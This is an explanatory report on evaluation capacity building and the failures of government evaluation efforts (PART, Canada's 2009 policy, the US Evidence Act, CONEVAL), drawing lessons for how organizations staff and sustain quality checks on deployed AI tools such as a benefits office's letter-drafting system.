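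Legara and colleagues deliberately provide no total score. They sort shortcomings into those that stop a rollout, those that limit it to a pilot and those that staff can monitor during the rollout. For example, doubts about whether sharing the data is legal might stop a project, while a shortage of training might only limit it to a pilot. A good budget therefore can't compensate for a missing legal basis, as it could if scores were averaged.

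The evidence for the framework is still thin. Legara and colleagues derived the five dimensions from these two projects, so the dimensions were bound to fit them. Neither project has reached broad rollout, so there is no successful project to compare them with, and two stalled projects can't show that each dimension is independently necessary. Legara and colleagues say that independent teams need to test the framework in other countries and sectors before anyone recommends it for general use. The framework also applies mainly before rollout, when reviewers can see plans for monitoring and maintenance but can't yet see whether anyone will follow them.

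### Counting what people do

After launch, an organization can measure its capacity from its own records. The three measures below are a proposal for the benefits office, and nobody has tested them as a set.

The first measure is the share of AI tools in use that were checked in the last 90 days. A check counts only if someone compared a sample of real outputs with a written standard and recorded the result. To calculate the share, the office needs a full list of its AI tools, including AI features in software it bought for other reasons. Low-risk tools need a check at least every 90 days. The letter-drafting tool should keep its monthly check because it produces 60,000 drafts in 90 days.

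The second measure is the number of days from finding a problem to fixing it. A problem counts as fixed when a fresh sample no longer shows it. The office should include problems that are still open, since leaving them out rewards delay. Suppose it fixed three problems in 5, 8 and 12 days, while four others have been open for 40, 70, 85 and 120 days. The median for the fixed problems is 8 days, but the median for all seven is at least 40 days.

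The third measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Without it, a quarter with no findings could mean either that the tool works well or that the reviewers aren't reading closely. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors in one quarter, the true rate could be from about 46 to 72 percent. Pooling four quarterly batches of that size narrows the range to about 7 percentage points either way.

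The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of measurement could diverge. The ratings are staff averages on three ECAI items, and the records cover the same quarter.

| ECAI item | Average rating (out of 4) | The office's records |
|---|---|---|
| I can fit evaluation into my daily work | 3.3 | 3 of 8 AI tools had a check in the last 90 days |
| We use evaluation results to improve services | 3.0 | 4 of 7 problems are still open, and the median age is at least 40 days |
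| I know how to analyze evaluation information | 3.3 | Reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors |

The average rating is 3.2, which would look like a strength on an ECAI chart. Yet five of the office's eight tools have had no recent check, including, say, one that flags claims for possible fraud. The caseworkers truthfully agree that evaluation is part of their work, because they grade letters every month. But the fraud tool belongs to another team, and no item on the questionnaire covers it.

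Staff can manipulate records too. They could glance at ten letters to meet the 90-day target, mark problems as fixed too early, or plant errors that are easy to spot. Someone other than the graders should choose the planted errors and confirm the fixes. The office should also keep the three figures separate, because a good catch rate on the letters doesn't make up for the five tools that nobody checks.

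A questionnaire can still help explain why the figures are poor, since records don't show whether people have time for checking or feel safe reporting a mistake. If the problem log is nearly empty and most caseworkers disagree that errors lead to "teachable moments," the office should find out whether people are keeping problems to themselves before it pays for more training in grading.

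## Does evaluation capacity building work, and does it last?

Evaluation capacity building (ECB) can work, at least for small organizations that get regular help. In two randomized trials, youth clubs that got such help evaluated their programs better and delivered them more closely to plan, though researchers measured little or no benefit to the young people. The evidence on whether the gains last is less encouraging, because many organizations drop a program within a few years of losing the money or help that started it.

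### What the published studies report

Evidence on ECB usually comes from published accounts of single projects. *A Research Synthesis of the Evaluation Capacity Building Literature* (Labin, Duffy and colleagues, 2012) organizes such accounts using a model built from the field's theoretical literature. The accounts describe gains in people's attitudes, knowledge and behavior, and changes in organizations' practices, leadership, culture and resources. Because ECB theory predicts the same outcomes, Labin and colleagues concluded that the field was ready for common measures, stronger research designs and more systematic reporting.

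The match is weaker evidence than it seems. A team that expects training to change attitudes will ask about attitudes afterwards, and trainees who have just spent two days with the team are likely to answer favorably. Without a comparison group, the team also can't tell whether the organization would have improved anyway, for example because a new director cared about data. The Hong Kong charity course did have a comparison group, and its trainees' self-rated attitudes rose much more than their self-rated practice.

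A synthesis of published work also leaves out projects that nobody wrote up. An evaluator who spends two years coaching a charity that then abandons evaluation has little reason to write an article about it, and the charity may not want one. Suppose 100 organizations try ECB and it works in 50. If evaluators publish 40 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, readers will find 20 successes and 5 failures and think ECB works 80 percent of the time.

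Researchers can reduce this problem by registering a trial publicly before they have results, which makes disappointing results harder to hide. RAND, a US research organization, registered both of the trials described next, and its researchers published the disappointing results along with the good ones.

### Two randomized trials of Getting To Outcomes

Getting To Outcomes is a support package centered on evaluation and its use. It began as a written guide, which RAND published in 2004, and takes staff through ten steps. The first six come before the program runs: staff assess needs, set goals, choose a program, check that it fits, check that they have the capacity to run it, and plan it. After running it, they evaluate the delivery and the results, use both evaluations to improve the next round, and work out how to keep the program going. Staff get worksheets for most steps, group training,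 and visits from an adviser who helps them do the work themselves.

Both trials took place in Boys and Girls Clubs, US charities that run after-school activities at sites with about seven to ten staff. Every site received the same youth program and training in how to teach it. About half, chosen at random, also received Getting To Outcomes support, so any difference between the groups should come from that support.

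In the first trial, 32 sites in Georgia and Alabama taught an eight-session course on preventing teenage pregnancy. They taught it once a year for two years, to a different group each time. The 16 supported sites received about 21 hours of help each in the first year and 34 in the second. The other 16 were supposed to receive none but received 4 or 5 hours a year.

In *Can implementation support help community-based settings better deliver evidence-based sexual health promotion*, Chinman, Acosta and colleagues (2016) compared how well staff did their work at sites with and without support. Interviewers scored each site on eight tasks, including planning and evaluation, from 1 (far from ideal practice) to 5 (close to it). Supported sites did better on all eight in the first year, so the support improved evaluation quickly. The interviewers knew which sites had support, because staff talked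 about it, and this may have raised the scores. Even so, supported sites averaged only 3.2 for outcome evaluation in the second year, slightly above the middle of the scale.

Other observers, who didn't know which sites had support, watched the sessions and noted whether staff carried out each activity fully, partly or not at all. This measures fidelity, meaning how closely staff follow the program's design. The table also includes the second trial, which used the same kind of rating.

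| Measure | Year 1, supported | Year 1, unsupported | Year 2, supported | Year 2, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of outcome evaluation, out of 5 (32 sites) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Activities delivered fully (32 sites) | 57% | 56% | 92% | 55% |
| Activities delivered fully (29 sites) | 65% | 68% | 87% | 66% |

The young people's results were much weaker. Chinman, Acosta and colleagues (2017), in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Getting To Outcomes' Impact on Sexual Health Outcomes*, compared their knowledge, attitudes and intentions before and after the course. In the first year the support made no difference. In the second, attitudes to condoms and intentions to use them improved more at supported sites, with an effect size of 0.09. An effect that small would put the average participant at a supported site ahead of about 54 percent of those at the other sites, compared with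 50 percent if there were no effect. The effects in the two years also didn't differ significantly from each other. Sexual behavior didn't differ between the groups in either year, but only 46 of the 580 young people who answered the follow-up surveys reported recent sex, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference.

The second trial, reported in *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* (Chinman, Ebener and colleagues, 2018), repeated the design with a different program and in a different place. It followed 29 sites around Los Angeles that taught CHOICE, a five-session course on alcohol and drugs. CHOICE is harder to teach than a scripted course because staff have to use motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for change instead of lecturing them. The 14 supported sites each received about 11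 hours of on-site help in the first year and 15 in the second. Fidelity again rose only in the second year, when supported sites also did better on two of the four measures of motivational interviewing.

Attitudes to cigarettes, alcohol and marijuana didn't differ between the groups in either year. These attitudes had little room to improve. At the start, about nine in ten participants said they definitely wouldn't smoke in the next six months, and under 4 percent had drunk alcohol in the past month. The trial therefore can't show whether better delivery would have helped young people at higher risk.

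Chinman co-wrote the original guide, so a developer was testing the product in both trials. This is unlikely to explain the fidelity results, because the observers didn't know which group staff were in. Staff did know, and those with support may have tried harder as a result, but if so, it didn't raise the share of activities they delivered fully in the first year.

### Why the second year was better

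After the first round, each supported site received a report summarizing its own data, including the observers' ratings and the young people's survey answers. An adviser then helped staff find the weak points and revise their plan. Chinman and colleagues credit this step for the jump in the second year, and the timing is consistent with that. Practice alone can't explain the improvement, because the unsupported sites also had a second year to practice and their fidelity did not change.

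However, the trials can't isolate the effect of the data. Supported sites also had another year of visits, with more hours than the first, and no group received only the visits or only the data. A site that got the same report by email, without an adviser, might have improved as much or not at all.

The researchers also did much of the measuring. Their observers rated the sessions, while club staff recorded attendance and helped run the surveys. Bourgeois and Cousins distinguish the capacity to do evaluation from the capacity to use it. The step that seems to have worked mainly built the capacity to use evaluation, while outsiders supplied much of the capacity to do it. A charity that spent the same hours teaching its staff to design surveys might not see the same gain.

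Another result from Los Angeles suggests that training achieves little without follow-up. The researchers gave free CHOICE training to three other youth organizations and did not contact them for six months, after which none had run the program. The unsupported sites in the trial did run it, perhaps because they had agreed to take part, received $2,000 a year and expected visits from observers. Because these sites were already doing more than an organization might after an ordinary training course, the trial may understate what the whole package adds.

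### After the support ended

Sustainment means that a practice continues after outside money or help ends. Acosta, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining an Evidence-Based Program Over Time*, tracked the 29 Los Angeles sites for two more years. One year after the support ended, the sites that had received it no longer delivered CHOICE with higher fidelity than the others. They were also no better overall at the tasks the package teaches, except evaluation.

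Evaluation was the skill that lasted, which is encouraging for ECB, though with several tasks and only 29 sites, a single difference could be due to chance. But the sites that evaluated better didn't deliver the program any better. Similarly, the benefits office might still grade its letters every month, yet its letters might be no more accurate than those of an office that had never graded any.

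Two years after the support ended, supported sites were more likely than unsupported ones to be running CHOICE. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies* (Riley-Gibson, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46 percent of supported sites were running it, compared with none of the 12 unsupported sites. The review dates this result to 24 months after the baseline, whereas Acosta and colleagues count two years from the end of the support. The difference between the groups is large, but 46 percent is only about six sites, and more than half of the supported sites had stopped.

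Riley-Gibson and colleagues searched for randomized trials of methods for keeping disease-prevention programs going in clinics and community settings. They found three, including the one in Los Angeles, and two of the three favored the sites that received help. The trials used 25 different methods and had only two in common, so it's unclear which methods matter. Riley-Gibson and colleagues also cite two earlier reviews of what happens after initial support ends. In one, covering 125 studies of health programs, most programs survived only in part. In the other, none of 18 school health programs continued in full.

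### Treatment organizations after federal grants

Larger grants haven't solved the problem. Between 2006 and 2010, the US government gave 84 community organizations about $300,000 a year each, typically for three years, to adopt the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach, a treatment for teenagers with drug or alcohol problems. *Associations between implementation characteristics and evidence-based practice sustainment* (Hunter, Han and colleagues, 2015) describes the grants and reports on 68 of the organizations.

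The grants paid for a checking routine as well as a treatment. Outside experts scored recordings of therapy sessions against a detailed manual and gave each clinician written feedback until the clinician was competent, then reviewed sessions at random. Supervisors at each organization also learned to score recordings so that they could take over. This is close to output verification for an AI tool, except that the reviewers checked therapy sessions instead of letters.

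Hunter, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting evidence-based treatment sustainment*, went back to 76 of the organizations to see how many of ten core elements remained. These included a certified supervisor on staff, supervision at least every two weeks, and supervisors who reviewed recorded sessions and suggested improvements. On average, about half of the ten were still in place. This measure is more useful than asking whether a program still exists, because an organization can continue a treatment in name without the supervision that maintains its quality.

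Other grant programs show the same decline. Hunter and colleagues (2015) cite a study of 77 youth programs in Pennsylvania that had received seed money. Two years after the money ended, 69 percent were still running, but 60 percent of those were reportedly operating at a lower level, so only about 28 percent of the original programs were still running without a reported reduction.

The government later changed its approach and gave grants to state agencies, which were supposed to set up lasting funding and training for the treatment across their states. Dopp, Bongard and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal progress toward sustainment*, studied 66 organizations that took part. When the funding ended, 71 percent were still offering the treatment, and an estimated 33 percent were still offering it five years later. The five-year figure is uncertain (plausibly about 19 to 48 percent) because few organizations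 had reached that point. The decline was statistically indistinguishable from the one a decade earlier. The true rates may be somewhat lower, since organizations that declined to join the study had fewer trained clinicians left.

Having trained people made a clear difference to whether organizations in both groups kept the treatment. In the later group, those that kept it had an average of 2.5 certified clinicians on staff when the grant ended, compared with about 1 at those that dropped it. Organizations were also more likely to keep the treatment if they had stable funding or if their staff found it simple. In the earlier group, 67 percent of the organizations that kept the treatment worked mainly on substance use, compared with 23 percent of those that dropped it.

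Evaluation capacity was less consistently linked to whether organizations kept the treatment. In the later group, staff at organizations that kept it rated their program evaluation at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.3 elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. In the earlier group there was no such link, and the organizations that dropped the treatment had slightly higher ratings. Staff gave these ratings after the outcome, so people whose program had survived may have rated its evaluation more favorably for that reason. In the interviews that Dopp and colleagues analyzed, nobody mentioned evaluation as a reason the treatment had lasted or ended. Good evaluation may help a program survive, but these studies provide much stronger evidence for the importance of money and trained staff.

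### A program that ended in one Nigerian city

A family planning program in Nigeria trained clinic staff and improved services in several cities. It ended in Ilorin in March 2015 but continued in Kaduna. *Assessing the sustainability of the Nigerian urban reproductive health initiative facility-level programming* (Speizer, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) compares the two cities using surveys of about 70 health facilities in Ilorin and 85 in Kaduna in 2011, 2014 and 2017. It combines 30 items, such as which contraceptives a facility had in stock and whether its staff had recent training, into an index of quality.

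Speizer and colleagues conclude that quality in Ilorin didn't keep up its strong upward trend after the program ended, but their averages support a milder conclusion. Between 2014 and 2017, the index rose by 0.40 in Ilorin and 0.43 in Kaduna. Kaduna had moved ahead by 2014, when both cities still had the program. Improvement slowed in both cities after 2014.

In Ilorin, the average number of staff per facility trained in family planning in the past year fell from 0.28 to 0.08, almost back to its level before the program, while in Kaduna it rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The number of new family planning clients per staff member at the typical facility also fell in Ilorin, from about 15 a year to 9, but rose in Kaduna from 16 to 21. Leaflets and a wider range of contraceptives stayed in place after the program left, but training in Ilorin dropped when nobody was organizing it.

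The researchers chose the two cities deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the results. The city averages include every facility in the survey, but the program had worked directly with only about three in ten of them.

### What carries over to checking AI tools

The most useful result for a deploying organization is that staff reviewed their own data with an adviser, changed their plan, and then saw improvement. The clubs could do this only once a year because their courses were annual, but Chinman and colleagues point out that an organization that ran its program more often could go through the process faster. The benefits office gets new results every month, so it could finish a second round within weeks. Nobody has tested whether learning depends on the number of rounds or the time between them.

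The Los Angeles sites each received only about 26 hours of help over two years, less than the 32.5 hours that the benefits office needs to grade a single monthly sample. But an adviser at a club worked with the two or three people who taught the course. In a benefits office with a hundred caseworkers, the same hours would reach the graders and perhaps one manager. The office would also have to grade its own letters, whereas researchers observed the clubs' sessions. Several offices could come closer to the conditions of the trials by sharing a team that grades samples and then visits each office to go through the results.

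Better checking is also more likely to produce visible results for AI output than for youth programs. A club can deliver every activity as designed and still not change what a 12-year-old thinks about alcohol. But if the benefits office finds that its letters state the wrong deadline and corrects the reference text, the next letters will have the right one. It is less certain that more people will then get the right payment, just as good delivery in the trials did not necessarily change lives.

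On the other hand, the clubs had more to fix. Staff at unsupported sites did not fully deliver about a third of the activities in one trial and nearly half in the other, so there were always weak points to report. If only 2 percent of the office's letters are wrong, most of what the graders read will be fine, and the trials offer no evidence on whether people keep grading when they rarely find a problem.

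The follow-up studies suggest planning from the start for outside help to end. If checks on AI tools lasted as long as the drug treatment did after the later grants, about three in ten offices would stop checking when their grant ended, and about two in three would have stopped within five years. The analogy is rough, since grading letters takes less skill than therapy and costs less to continue. But grading is also easier to drop unnoticed. Patients and staff can see when a clinic stops offering a treatment, whereas an office that stops grading still sends out 20,000 letters a month.

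## Why have large evaluation efforts failed?

Some of the largest government evaluation efforts have also disappointed, even though governments have far more money and authority than a youth club. The United States built one effort around ratings and another around legal duties. Canada tried to evaluate nearly all its program spending, and Mexico relied on an independent council. Defenders of all four can point to real achievements.

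### The US Program Assessment Rating Tool

In 2002 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, introduced a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). OMB staff used it to judge federal programs on 25 questions, plus a few for particular types of program such as grants or loans. Results made up half of the score, and purpose, planning and management made up the rest. Each program received one of four ratings, from "effective" to "ineffective". If OMB decided that a program's measures or data were inadequate, it rated the program "results not demonstrated" regardless of its score. OMB planned to assess a fifth of the budget each year and all of it within five years.

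*Performance Budgeting* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, found that almost half of the 234 programs in the first round were rated "results not demonstrated". OMB generally proposed more money for programs with good ratings and less for those it called ineffective. But the scores never explained more than about 15 percent of the variation in proposed funding. Among discretionary programs, whose money Congress sets directly, the scores had a statistically significant effect only for the smallest third.

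A loose link between ratings and funding isn't necessarily a fault, because a rating can be a poor guide to what a program needs. OMB rated a tax-credit compliance effort ineffective but proposed more money for it, because the Internal Revenue Service had a plan to fix it. OMB proposed less money for a nuclear security program it had rated effective, because the program still had money it couldn't spend.

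These were only the president's proposals, though, and Congress decides how much funding programs get. Wang and Biedermann (2012), in *PART*, analyzed more than 1,000 assessments from 2004 to 2008 and found that programs with better ratings received higher appropriations, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Heinrich (2010), in *How Credible is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, found that programs with better evidence tended to get better ratings, but with no discernible effect on their funding over time.

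One likely reason the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) failed is that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sometimes set goals without Congress. The Government Accountability Office had warned that two earlier attempts to tie budgets to results failed partly because the executive branch developed the measures without Congress. A 1993 law required agencies to consult Congress when setting goals, but OMB sometimes replaced those goals with its own. Members of Congress had little reason to trust a tool that the president's budget office had designed and applied, and OMB's staff also interpreted some of the questions inconsistently. *Federal performance budgeting and the US system of separation of powers*, a study of the six years in which OMB used PART, found that Congress's exposure to the tool was only moderate.

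PART's defenders can point to its effect on management. Agency officials told GAO that the questionnaire brought budget, planning and program staff together, since none of them could complete it alone, and that programs OMB rarely reviewed got some attention. In later testimony, GAO also credited OMB with inviting scrutiny by putting its reviews online. Of the 612 recommendations from the first round, 82 percent concerned how agencies designed, assessed or ran programs. One was about foster care, where the federal government was in effect rewarding states for keeping children in care instead of finding them permanent homes. A recommendation like that is more useful to a manager than a one-word rating.

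At the first round's rate, five years of assessments would have produced about 3,000 recommendations, but in 2004 OMB had no central system for tracking whether agencies acted on them. GAO advised OMB to set one up and later recorded that advice as implemented. GAO also asked OMB to reconsider assessing every program and to concentrate instead on groups of related programs, chosen by priority, cost and risk.

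### Canada's 2009 Policy on Evaluation

Canada's 2009 Policy on Evaluation demanded more than a questionnaire. It required departments to fully evaluate all their direct program spending every five years. Before that, from 2004 to 2009, evaluations in six departments covered between 5 and 13 percent of spending a year, according to an audit described on openparliament.ca. At that pace, evaluating everything once would have taken between 8 and 20 years.

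Each evaluation also had to address five set issues, including whether people still needed the program and whether it achieved its goals at a reasonable cost. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy on Evaluation*, the coverage rule took effect gradually between April 2009 and March 2013 to give departments time to build capacity. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government spending, and the Secretariat is its staff.

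The Secretariat's 2013–14 review, *Evaluation of the 2009 Policy on Evaluation*, notes that the Secretariat had expected departments to need more money for evaluation. Government-wide spending reviews followed instead. The last row of the table below is a rough calculation from the figures above it.

| Large departments and agencies | 2008–09 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | 134 | 123 |
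| Full-time evaluation staff | 418 | 459 |
| Evaluation money | $57.2 million | $56.2 million |
| Average program spending covered by one evaluation | $44 million | $78 million |
| Evaluation money per $100 of spending covered | about 97 cents | about 59 cents |

The Secretariat reports that evaluation money fell by 8 percent over these years. But its total for 2008–09 includes $3.7 million that heads of evaluation didn't manage, a category it had stopped counting by 2012–13. The table leaves that money out, which reduces the fall to about 2 percent. Departments therefore had roughly the same money and a much bigger job. They spent less on consultants, hired more of their own staff and evaluated programs in groups.

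Grouping programs into one evaluation let departments cover more spending and gave senior managers a view across related programs. But the managers of individual programs sometimes learned too little about their own program to improve it. Departments also diverted evaluators from urgent questions to small or low-risk programs whose turn had come. One head of evaluation estimated that legal and policy requirements determined up to 80 percent of the unit's plan. Some evaluations came too early to be useful because the program was new or had collected little data.

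The rules allowed departments to evaluate low-risk programs more lightly. Many didn't use this freedom fully, because the Secretariat also graded each department's management, and departments feared that a lighter evaluation would lower their grade. A few people also told the reviewers that publishing reports online sometimes made the reporting less critical, because of the internal discussion beforehand.

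Evidence conflicts on whether the evaluations influenced decisions. In 2012–13, 96 percent of large organizations told the Secretariat they used all or almost all relevant evaluations in their requests to the Treasury Board for money. The Auditor General of Canada's *Status Report on Evaluating the Effectiveness of Programs* (2013) describes a random sample of 32 such requests, of which 22 presented no evaluation findings. The sample is the better guide to what decision makers saw, because the Auditor General looked at the documents, while the Secretariat relied on departments' own reports. Both figures could be right, since a department might use every evaluation it has and still make most of its requests for programs that nobody has evaluated recently. The Auditor General also found that a lack of performance data had hampered 14 of the 20 evaluations that three departments completed in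 2011–12.

Supporters of full coverage had good arguments. Some programs received their first evaluation because of the rule, and a few of these evaluations led to improvements. In the Secretariat's survey, 81 percent of program managers called evaluations at least somewhat useful for improving programs. Deputy heads valued the rule for keeping problems from being "swept under the carpet". These opinions deserve some caution because the unit responsible for the policy helped review it, although outside consultants assessed the policy's performance and departments chose many of the example evaluations.

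The same review suggests that leadership did more than coverage to promote the use of evaluation. Evaluators rated each factor's effect on use from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The engagement of a department's evaluation committee averaged 0.68 and senior managers' support 0.60. The five-year rule averaged 0.08 and project timelines −0.28.

The first full five-year cycle, which began in April 2013, never finished. In July 2016 a new Policy on Results replaced the 2009 policy, and the government closed the Secretariat's Centre of Excellence for Evaluation, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Evaluation in the Government of Canada*. Under Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Results* (2016), departments still have to evaluate grant programs that spend $5 million or more a year at least once every five years, as a 2006 law requires. They plan other evaluations according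 to risk and need. Large departments must also list the spending they don't intend to evaluate, with their reasons and the year it was last evaluated.

Canada is now loosening these rules too. Faragone (2026), an official at the Treasury Board Secretariat, reports in the presentation *Treasury Board Policy on Results* that a 2024 review found small departments struggling to meet the requirements. To save money, the Secretariat proposes to require fewer evaluations of grants and to drop the independent assessment of each large department's evaluation unit every five years. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) sets a target of evaluating at least 65 percent of programs within five years. The measure is new, with no earlier results to show whether coverage has risen or fallen since 2016. In April 2026 the Secretariat was still briefing its minister on the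 redesign.

### The US Evidence Act

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, required federal agencies to name evaluation officers, publish yearly evaluation plans and assess their own capacity for evaluation. Agencies also had to write learning agendas, which are multi-year lists of the questions they need evidence to answer. In a November 2024 survey reported by the Data Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in government, 83 percent of federal evaluation officials said the Act was helping them achieve their missions.

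Three months later, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that it had terminated 89 Department of Education research contracts, which it valued at $881 million. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that the contracts funded evaluations of federal education spending and work on reading and math teaching, and that many of the projects were nearly finished. Canceling a nearly finished study saves much less than the contract's full value and may lose the findings. DOGE also ended the contract for a student dataset that the government needs to allocate $18 billion a year to high-poverty schools.

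The department defended the cuts as removing "waste, fraud and abuse". A government may reasonably end studies that cost more than they are worth, but the department ended so many at once, some of them nearly complete, that it seems unlikely to have judged the value of each one.

The cuts went beyond education. By mid-February 2025, the Data Foundation was reporting that several agencies had eliminated research offices. *The Irreparable Damage Being Done to Federal Policy Research and Evaluation* (2025), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes mass layoffs of evaluation researchers as contracts ended. The damage could outlast the cuts because specialists who find other work may not return when funding is restored.

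Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose to break up a research office that studied programs such as Head Start, which serves young children from poor families. The New Republic obtained an internal memo that moved the office's research to the offices in charge of child welfare, early childhood and family assistance. Program managers might pay more attention to research that their own office does, but they would also decide which questions to ask about their own programs.

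Agencies could make all these cuts while the Act remained law, and they kept up much of the paperwork. The Data Foundation's *Evidence Capacity Pulse Report* (2025) found in June that some agencies were issuing evaluation plans for fiscal 2026 and drafting new learning agendas. HHS also published a plan for that year. The Act required agencies to plan and report, but it didn't set aside money for the studies in the plans.

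It is unclear how much capacity remains. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking* says much of several decades' progress has been erased, but the continuing plans show that some of the structure survives. The Data Foundation's *2025 in Review* relies partly on confidential reports from people who work with federal evidence. These reports are a reasonable way to learn about unannounced changes at agencies, but they can't show how many evaluators are left.

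### Mexico's CONEVAL

Mexico had an evaluator that was more independent than any of these offices. A social development law published in January 2004 led to the creation of the National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL), which measured poverty, evaluated social programs and recommended changes to them.

In November 2024 Mexico's Congress passed a constitutional reform that abolished several autonomous bodies and regulators, including CONEVAL. The reform became law on December 20, according to a timeline in *Consejo Consultivo Nacional Segunda Sesión 2025* (2025) from SNIEG, the national statistical system. The lower house approved the necessary changes to ordinary laws in June 2025. The national statistics institute, INEGI, took over CONEVAL's functions on July 17, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2025).

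The government presented the reform as administrative simplification. INEGI already ran the household income survey behind the poverty figures, so one body could now collect the data and calculate the results. INEGI is autonomous too, and it promised to do the new work independently and in a way others could replicate.

*Diputados aprueban la extinción del Coneval* (Rojas, 2025) reports that Lorena Piñón, an opposition deputy, objected to combining the two jobs because counting a population and measuring its poverty are different sciences. Others in the opposition accused the government of wanting to evaluate itself. That charge would be stronger if the work had gone to a ministry, but INEGI's formal independence doesn't guarantee that it will criticize social programs freely. An evaluator has to tell ministers which programs are failing, which a statistics office doesn't have to do when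 it publishes a poverty rate.

Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia (2025), a group of Mexican think tanks, called the end of CONEVAL a significant institutional loss. A few weeks later, INEGI published its first poverty figures. In *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI para mantener una medición* (2025), the group credited INEGI with professional work and with keeping CONEVAL's historical records available. The figures showed that poverty had fallen, but the group wanted INEGI to resolve whether some of them, such as those on access to health care and water, were comparable with earlier years. Such doubts are awkward for a new evaluator when its first results favor the government that appointed it.

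Poverty measurement survived the change, but the fate of program evaluation is less clear. One reason may be that the law gives poverty figures a regular use. Under the amended text in the Diario Oficial de la Federación, Mexico's official gazette, the government must use the figures and evaluation results each year to review which areas get priority. The lower house then declares those areas when it approves the budget. The government can't easily identify poor areas without poverty figures, but it can do so without a critical report on a program.

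CONEVAL's legal status also gave it about eight months between the vote in Congress and the handover. In that time, Coneval (2025) publicly appealed for the state to continue its work on poverty measurement and evaluation. The American researchers whose contracts DOGE terminated had no comparable period to hand over their work.

### How checks on AI tools could fail in the same ways

None of these governments was evaluating AI tools, so the right-hand column of the next table is inference, and no study has tested the matches. People also already regard all four efforts as disappointments, so these cases can't show how often organizations with the same weaknesses do well.

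| Failure mechanism | Where it appeared | Plausible failure in checking AI tools (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers don't use the ratings | PART | Head office scores every tool, but the managers who renew contracts never agreed to the scale |
| A coverage rule spreads staff thin | Canada | Two people must review every tool each year, so risky tools get no more time than trivial ones |
| Evaluators lack the data they need | PART, Canada | The system doesn't keep the AI's drafts, so reviewers can only record "unknown" |
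| Grading the evaluators makes them cautious | Canada | Reviewers complete the longest form for every tool because an auditor will check the forms |
| The law requires plans but doesn't protect money | Evidence Act | An AI officer still publishes a monitoring plan after the contract for graders ends |
| The evaluator depends on political favor | CONEVAL, Evidence Act | A new chief executive moves the checking into the department that bought the tools |

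The comparison with program evaluation is closest for coverage, because the problem is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a city requires a team of two to review each of its 60 AI tools every year. If the pair has 3,000 hours a year for reviews, each tool gets 50 hours, whether it schedules meetings or drafts letters about stopped payments. Grading the benefits office's letters every month takes 390 hours a year, so 50 hours would be enough for about a month and a half, and the tool would then go unchecked until the next year.

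Under a different rule, the pair could spend 390 hours on each of the five riskiest tools, leaving 1,050 hours, or about 19 each, for the other 55. But the city has to know which tools are risky, and a tool that looks harmless on a list may not be. Some of the Canadians who wanted to return to planning by risk accepted that departments might first need one full round of evaluations to check that they had judged the risks correctly. For the city, that could mean looking briefly at all 60 tools in the first year, then spending more time on the riskier ones.

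The pair might also copy the Canadian departments and review similar tools together. Suppose five chatbots answer equal numbers of questions, and four have an error rate of 2 percent while the fifth has an error rate of 12 percent. A joint review would report a combined error rate of 4 percent, so the city would have covered all five chatbots without finding the one that needs fixing.

The comparison with PART is looser, because reviewers can usually judge whether a letter states the right deadline, while OMB had to judge whether whole programs achieved their goals. So fewer AI tools should end up with no demonstrated results, provided the organization keeps its records. But ratings of AI tools can go unused for the same reasons as PART ratings. The manager of a benefits office can't tell from a "red" score what to do, and may dispute the scale if they helped choose the tool. A finding that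 letters in Spanish leave out the right to appeal is harder to dismiss, and staff know how to fix it.

The Evidence Act suggests that having an officer and a plan is weak evidence that checking continues. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a named AI officer and a yearly monitoring plan, and the hospital also pays outside clinicians to grade a sample of AI-written notes. If a new finance director cancels the clinicians' contract, the officer can still write the plan, and the hospital still complies with its policy. The number of notes that clinicians graded last month is better evidence, because naming an officer is easy, as the American hospital survey showed. Laws aimed at AI could leave the same gap if they require only officers and plans.

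In companies and charities, one executive often decides whether a checking team exists, much as political favor can decide it in government. An organization may move the team for sensible reasons, as Mexico's government said it was doing, and still lose the ability to compare results. Suppose the benefits office hands its monthly grading to a new team. The old team counted a letter as wrong if it left out the right to appeal, but the new team counts only wrong rules, amounts and deadlines. The old team finds 16 errors in its last 390 letters, or 4.1 percent. The new team finds 10 in its first 390, or 2.6 percent. Managers conclude that the tool has improved, although the change in what counts as an error could explain the drop.

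If both teams graded the same 390 letters during the handover, they could see how much of the change came from the definition. The office would need to do this only once.

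## Who should do the checking?

An organization can check its AI tools with its own staff or pay outsiders, and it can place those staff in a central unit or spread them among the teams that use the tools. Program evaluators have tried all these arrangements, and their experience favors a mix in which people who know the work judge individual outputs, while someone outside their team draws the sample, maintains the standard and reports the results.

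### Inside and outside evaluators

Outsiders bring skills that an organization may need only a few times a year, and they can criticize a tool without worrying about their next promotion. Few organizations do without them entirely. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2003) examined five US agencies that needed expertise in both research methods and the subject matter of their programs, and found that all five typically hired experts for specialized analyses.

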